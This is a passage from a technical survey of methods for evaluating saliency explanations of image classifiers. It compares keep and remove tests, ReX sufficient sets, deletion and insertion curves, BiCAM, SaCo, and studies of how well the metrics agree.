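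Nine methods form 36 pairs. Keeping patches and removing them put the two methods in the same order in 33 of these pairs on the digits, but in only 19 on the clothes. Kendall's tau, a standard measure of agreement between rankings, is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in opposite order, divided by the total. A value of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Tau is 0.83 for the digits and 0.06 for the clothes. Readers who saw only one test's results on the clothes would therefore have almost no idea how the methods rank on the other.

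The tests also differ in how much of the image they blank out. Keeping 25 pixels of a digit blanks 97% of it, while removing them blanks 3%. The image left after removal is therefore much closer to the classifier's training data, so missingness bias should affect it less. But removing so few pixels rarely changes the classifier's output if the evidence is spread across the image.

### Many selections can pass

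The keep test is easy to pass when the evidence is redundant. Suppose again that 6 of the 49 patches in a digit are decisive, and that an explanation selects 6 patches, which it can do in 13,983,816 ways.

| What the classifier needs to see | Selections that preserve the answer when kept | Selections that change the answer when removed |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the six | 7,887,362 | 1 |
| All six | 1 | 7,887,362 |

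If the classifier needs only one of the six decisive patches, more than half of all selections pass the keep test, including many with five irrelevant patches, while only the complete set of six passes the removal test. If the classifier needs all six, the removal test is easier to pass. Passing the keep test is therefore strong evidence for a selection only when the classifier needs all six patches, and passing the removal test only when one is enough. Experimenters usually don't know which kind of classifier they are testing.

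Different groups of features can predict a model's output about equally well, which makes it hard to say which group is the right explanation. Liang and colleagues call this the model identifiability problem. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* illustrates it with photographs. In a picture of a starfish, four separate groups of pixels are each enough for the classifier to answer "starfish". In a picture of a bus with a person standing in front of it, the rear tyre alone is enough for "bus", but the front tyre is enough only with a small piece of the rear one. The paper doesn't count how many photographs have more than one sufficient group.

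Some sufficient sets contain nothing that a person would recognise. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) looked for small groups of pixels that keep a classifier confident of its answer when all the others are masked. On CIFAR-10, their search starts from the full image and repeatedly masks the pixel whose removal lowers the classifier's confidence least. For the larger ImageNet photographs, they use gradients to mask many pixels at once. The remaining pixels can look like scattered noise, yet the classifier still assigns the original class with high confidence. Carter and colleagues use the term overinterpretation for confident predictions based on patterns that mean nothing to people.

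An explanation made of such pixels would score perfectly on prediction agreement. It would be correct in a narrow sense, since the pixels do produce the answer on a masked background. But the classifier may not have relied on them in the full photograph, where the object's outline and texture were also available. A search through thousands of candidate sets is good at finding pixels that happen to trigger the class, just as a selector can learn to exploit a classifier's odd responses to black areas. Removing the pixels is a useful check but not a decisive one, because redundant evidence can hide their effect, as it can in ROAR.

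### Searching for the smallest sufficient set

If many selections are sufficient, one response is to ask for the smallest. ReX, the tool presented in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, does this with a definition from the theory of actual causality, which deals with what caused a particular event rather than with what causes such events in general. The paper treats the classifier as a causal model with one on-off variable per pixel and a single output. The output is 1 if the masked image gets the same class as the full one. An explanation is then a set of pixels that meets two conditions:

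1. With everything else masked, showing these pixels makes the output 1.
2. No smaller set chosen from among them does the same.

The second condition excludes sets that contain unnecessary patches. For the either-patch classifier, {A} and {B} are both explanations, but {A, B} is not, because either patch could be dropped. For the both-patches classifier, {A, B} is the only explanation. If a completely masked image already gets the original class, the only explanation is the empty set, an odd consequence that the paper accepts. For example, if a digit classifier outputs "3" for a blank image, the explanation for every image it classifies as a 3 is empty.

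The paper also defines a score for single pixels, called sufficient responsibility. It is one divided by the size of the smallest explanation that contains the pixel, or zero if no explanation does. A and B each have a responsibility of 1 for the either-patch classifier and 1/2 for the both-patches classifier. Calculating the score exactly would mean testing every subset of pixels, so ReX approximates it.

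1. Cut the image into four rectangles at random.
2. Run the classifier on every combination of visible rectangles. There are 15, but the full image is one of them and its class is already known.
3. Give a rectangle that is enough by itself a responsibility of 1, and two rectangles that work only together 1/2 each.
4. Cut the successful rectangles into four again, and continue until they contain fewer than ten pixels or all four have the same responsibility. If two rectangles work only together, leave one intact while refining the other.
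5. Repeat the procedure from 20 random starting cuts and average the results into a map.
6. Add pixels to a masked image in order of responsibility until the original class returns.

The last step guarantees a sufficient set of pixels but not a minimal one, since pixels added early may turn out to be unnecessary. To compare ReX with other methods, the paper also applied this step to their maps and measured what percentage of the pixels each method needed for a sufficient set. The table gives the averages for a set of ImageNet photographs.

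| Method | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-Large | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3 | 2.9 | 16.9 |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9 | 3.4 | 62.8 |
| LIME | 6.5 | 4.9 | 22.5 |
| RISE | 10.3 | 6.2 | 33.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 40.6 | 34.1 | 47.1 |

ReX needed the fewest pixels on all three networks, though its lead over Grad-CAM on ConvNeXt-Large was small. The comparison favors ReX because ReX builds its map by testing which regions are sufficient, and the comparison measures the same property.

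The difference between the networks matters more for the choice of $k$. The paper gives the average size of ReX's explanations as 3% to 5% of the image, which is true for the two convolutional networks, but on the vision transformer the averages for four collections of photographs range from 14% to 22%. A keep test with 10% of the pixels would be lenient for ResNet-50 and strict for this transformer, even with the same explanation method. Part of the reason may be that each of the transformer's tokens covers 32×32 pixels, so keeping a small irregular group of pixels leaves many tokens partly blank.

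### What a fixed k leaves out

ReX lets the size of the explanation vary, while prediction agreement and ACE fix it in advance. Keeping or removing each patch also doesn't test the relative scores of the patches that are kept. Scores of 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05 imply that one patch made nearly all of the contribution, while four scores of 0.25 imply equal contributions, and keeping all four patches can't show which set of scores is right.

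Keeping only the top-k patches also removes evidence against the class. In *What Helps—and What Hurts*, Su and Luo (2026) give a vision transformer a photograph of an elephant and a zebra. Their method, BiCAM, gives the elephant positive scores for the class "tusker" and the zebra negative ones, and the signs switch when the class is "zebra". BiCAM combines attention weights, the content of each token and the gradient of the class score, and sums the results over the last two thirds of the layers. Many similar methods set negative values to zero during the calculation, but BiCAM keeps them.

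Because a top-k selection leaves the zebra out, it can raise the probability of "tusker" above its value on the full image. Suppose the probability is 0.60 on the full image, 0.95 on the elephant patches alone and 0.50 on random patches. The individual causal effect is then 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45. Restoring the original probability would have given an effect of only 0.10, so most of the effect comes from removing the zebra.

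Such gains occur in practice. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* divides its insertion curves by the probability on the full image, so an area above 1 means that partial images scored higher on average than full ones. For ReX with ResNet-50, the area was 1.22 on VOC2012, whose photographs often contain several objects. The paper attributes areas above 1 to pixels that lower the classifier's confidence and are inserted last.

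Su and Luo point out that BiCAM's negative values describe how the class score would respond to a very small change in the token, which may differ from the effect of deleting the patch. Negative scores therefore still need a direct test, such as removing the patches that have them and checking whether the class probability rises.

### Deletion curves and the order of removal

Deletion curves, like those in the breast MRI study, remove patches from most to least important, and a smaller area under the curve is better. When the least important patches are removed first, a larger area is better. This second curve shows the result of the keep test at every value of $k$. It is also the insertion curve read backwards, provided both use the same replacement value.

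The next table shows both orders applied to the toy classifiers. The image has four patches, of which C and D are irrelevant, and the explanation correctly ranks the patches A, B, C, D.

| Classifier and order | 0 removed | 1 removed | 2 removed | 3 removed | 4 removed | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either patch, most important first | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| Either patch, least important first | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.84 |
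| Both patches, most important first | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Both patches, least important first | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.61 |

The ranking is perfect in both cases, but the deletion area is more than twice as large for the either-patch classifier because the prediction does not change until both patches are removed. This supports the objection in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* that deletion depends on how many sufficient sets an image contains. ReX's map for the starfish had a good insertion area of 0.97 but an apparently poor deletion area of 0.32, because four groups of pixels had to be removed. The map for a bison with a single important region had a deletion area of 0.10.

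The paper therefore recommends insertion curves and the size of the explanation instead, but these have the opposite bias. In the table, the least-important-first area falls from 0.84 to 0.61 when the classifier needs both patches, even though the ranking is still perfect.

The same experiments show that deletion and sufficiency results can differ widely. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, GradientSHAP, which estimates SHAP values from gradients, had the best deletion area, 0.098, but needed 28.6% of the pixels to recover the original class. ReX needed only 3.3%, though its deletion area was worse, at 0.340. Redundant evidence can't fully explain this difference, because both methods were tested on the same photographs. GradientSHAP may give its highest scores to scattered pixels, and Wang and Wang's experiments with random masking suggest that blacking out scattered pixels damages texture across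 the whole image.

Su and Luo combine the two orders into one number, which they call faithfulness:

$$\text{gap} = \text{AUC}_{\text{least first}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{most first}}$$

The gap is 0.45 for both toy classifiers, so the opposite biases cancel. A random ranking has an expected gap of zero because it chooses its top and bottom patches arbitrarily. The gap therefore has a zero baseline, as ACE does, and doesn't require a separate set of random-patch images.

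BiCAM was tested on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that divides each photograph into 196 patches, by setting the patches to zero one at a time. AG-CAM and attention rollout are earlier methods based on attention.

| Photographs | Method | Least important first | Most important first | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Attention rollout | 0.474 | 0.205 | 0.269 |
| ImageNet | AG-CAM | 0.530 | 0.161 | 0.369 |
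| ImageNet | BiCAM | 0.548 | 0.165 | 0.382 |
| VOC, two classes | Attention rollout | 0.862 | 0.714 | 0.148 |
| VOC, two classes | AG-CAM | 0.928 | 0.501 | 0.427 |
| VOC, two classes | BiCAM | 0.931 | 0.469 | 0.463 |

BiCAM has the largest gap on both ImageNet and VOC. On ImageNet, AG-CAM was slightly better at finding patches whose removal hurts the prediction, and BiCAM leads only because the patches it keeps preserve the prediction better. BiCAM's lead over attention rollout comes mostly from the keep side on ImageNet, but almost four fifths of it comes from the removal side on VOC. These differences aren't visible in the gap alone, so the two areas are worth reporting next to it. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* runs both orders on a vision transformer and keeps the two areas separate.

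### SaCo and the size of the scores

A deletion curve uses the order of the patch scores but not their size. It also removes patches cumulatively, so the effect of removing the tenth group depends on the nine already removed. *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* compares three maps, one of them random, on a photograph of a linnet. For each map, removing the top 30% of the pixels lowered the classifier's confidence by more than 0.9. Removing more pixels after that made almost no difference, and all three maps got high scores.

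The paper's alternative is the Salience-guided Faithfulness Coefficient, or SaCo. It sorts the pixels by score, divides them into $K$ groups of equal size, usually ten, and adds up the scores in each group to get $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots \ge s_K$. It then removes each group by itself from the full image, fills it with the image's mean colour, and records the drop in probability, $d_i$. Finally, it compares every pair of groups:

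$$F = \frac{\sum_{i<j} c_{ij}\,(s_i - s_j)}{\sum_{i<j} (s_i - s_j)}$$

Here $c_{ij}$ is 1 if $d_i \ge d_j$, as the explanation implies, and −1 otherwise. Suppose three groups have scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and removing them lowers the probability by 0.20, 0.05 and 0.10. Removing the first group lowers the probability most, as its score implies, so its score differences from the other two, 0.3 and 0.5, are added. Removing the second group lowers the probability less than removing the third, despite its higher score, so their difference of 0.2 is subtracted. The differences total 1.0, so $F$ is 0.6. A wrong order lowers $F$ more when the difference in scores is larger.

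$F$ lies between −1 and 1, and its expected value for a random map is zero. In tests on three vision transformers and three image datasets, random maps scored near zero on $F$ but sometimes beat published methods on the older removal measures. Integrated gradients ranked best on three measures that remove the most important pixels first, and worst on one that removes the least important first. The paper calls the last measure "comprehensiveness", although *ERASER* uses that name for the effect of removing the important words.

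SaCo uses the size of the scores but only the order of the effects. It treats a drop of 0.002 against one of 0.001 the same as a drop of 0.9 against one of zero. This is a serious weakness when the evidence is redundant. If A and B fall into different groups, removing either group leaves the either-patch classifier at 0.95. Every drop is then zero and every comparison counts as correct, so any map with A and B in separate groups gets a perfect $F$ of 1, even if it ranks them last. With a real network, tiny differences between the drops would determine the score.

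Like the choice of $k$, the number of groups, $K$, affects how methods rank. On ImageNet, Partial LRP scored 0.463 and ATTCAT scored 0.318 with five groups. With twenty groups, Partial LRP fell to 0.228 and ATTCAT rose to 0.362.

### How far the measures agree

If all these measures captured faithfulness, they should mostly favour the same explanations. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* was an early test of this. It used four saliency methods, an edge detector and one convolutional network with 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10. It removed up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels in each image and, for each order of removal, averaged the fall in confidence over the steps.

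The ranking of methods reversed with the order in which pixels were removed. When the most important pixels were removed first, gradient × input or SHAP scored best, depending on the replacement value. When the least important were removed first, the best methods were deep Taylor decomposition, which passes the output back through the layers, and the edge detector, which doesn't use the classifier. One reason is that an edge detector gives low scores to large areas of even colour, and filling part of such an area with the mean colour loses little information. Gradient × input and SHAP did worse than random in the least-important-first test because their most negative pixels were removed first. They did better than random on the 1,600 images where the classifier's confidence was at most 0.8. When a classifier is already 99% confident, removing evidence against its answer can barely raise its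 confidence.

The paper also used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how consistently a metric ranks the methods across images. Alpha is 1 when the ranking is the same for every image and 0 when the rankings agree no more than expected by chance. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value was 0.48, or 0.37 without the edge detector. An average over 10,000 images can still be precise, but it gives little information about which explanation to trust for a new image.

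A good explanation should produce a large fall in confidence when the most important pixels are removed first and a small fall when the least important are removed first. If the two measures agreed about which images have good explanations, the correlation between the falls should therefore be negative. The reported correlations were all positive, from 0.11 for the edge detector to 0.77 for SHAP. This suggests that both measures partly reflect how sensitive the classifier is to missing pixels in a given image, regardless of which ones are missing.

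These results come from one small network, and the paper uses them to illustrate what can go wrong. *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* later compared metrics on three transformers. Four cumulative-removal metrics had an average rank correlation of 0.48 with one another, while SaCo's correlations with them were between 0.18 and 0.22. The paper concludes that SaCo captures something the others miss. The figures are consistent with this, but a noisy metric would also have low correlations.

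The broadest comparison, *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision* by Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, applied 14 metrics to nine saliency methods and three dummy maps: random noise, an edge detector and a bright spot in the centre of the image. It used 2,000 ImageNet photographs with two convolutional networks and 2,000 CIFAR-10 images with one. Six of the metrics measure faithfulness, and the others measure properties such as simplicity or stability. Stassin and colleagues consider two metrics potentially redundant if Kendall's tau is above 0.9. Twelve maps form 66 pairs, so two metrics meet this threshold only if they rank at most three pairs in the opposite order.

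The correlation between sparseness and complexity, two metrics for simplicity, passed that threshold in every setting, with values from 0.94 to 1.0. No pair of faithfulness metrics did, and none even had a statistically significant correlation in all three settings. The closest pair on ImageNet had correlations of 0.82 and 0.73 for the two networks, and both of its metrics compare the scores of pixels with the fall in probability when those pixels are missing. Using a different replacement value could also change a single metric's ranking. The correlation between replacement values was sometimes below 0.2 for pixel flipping, a deletion test on pixels, but always above 0.85 for selectivity, which removes whole patches. This is mildly encouraging for tests based on patches, although the study didn't include prediction agreement or ACE.

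None of the faithfulness metrics ranked all three dummies poorly in every setting. Pixel flipping and selectivity both ranked random noise well on ResNet-50, and one metric ranked the central spot best on one dataset and worst on the other. The good ranks for random noise are the clearest failure, since noise contains no information about the image or the classifier. The other two dummies are harder to judge because objects usually appear near the middle of a photograph and classifiers do use edges, so a map made without the classifier can still mark pixels that matter to it. A good rank for the central spot may mean that the metric is wrong, or that the spot covers much of what the classifier uses.
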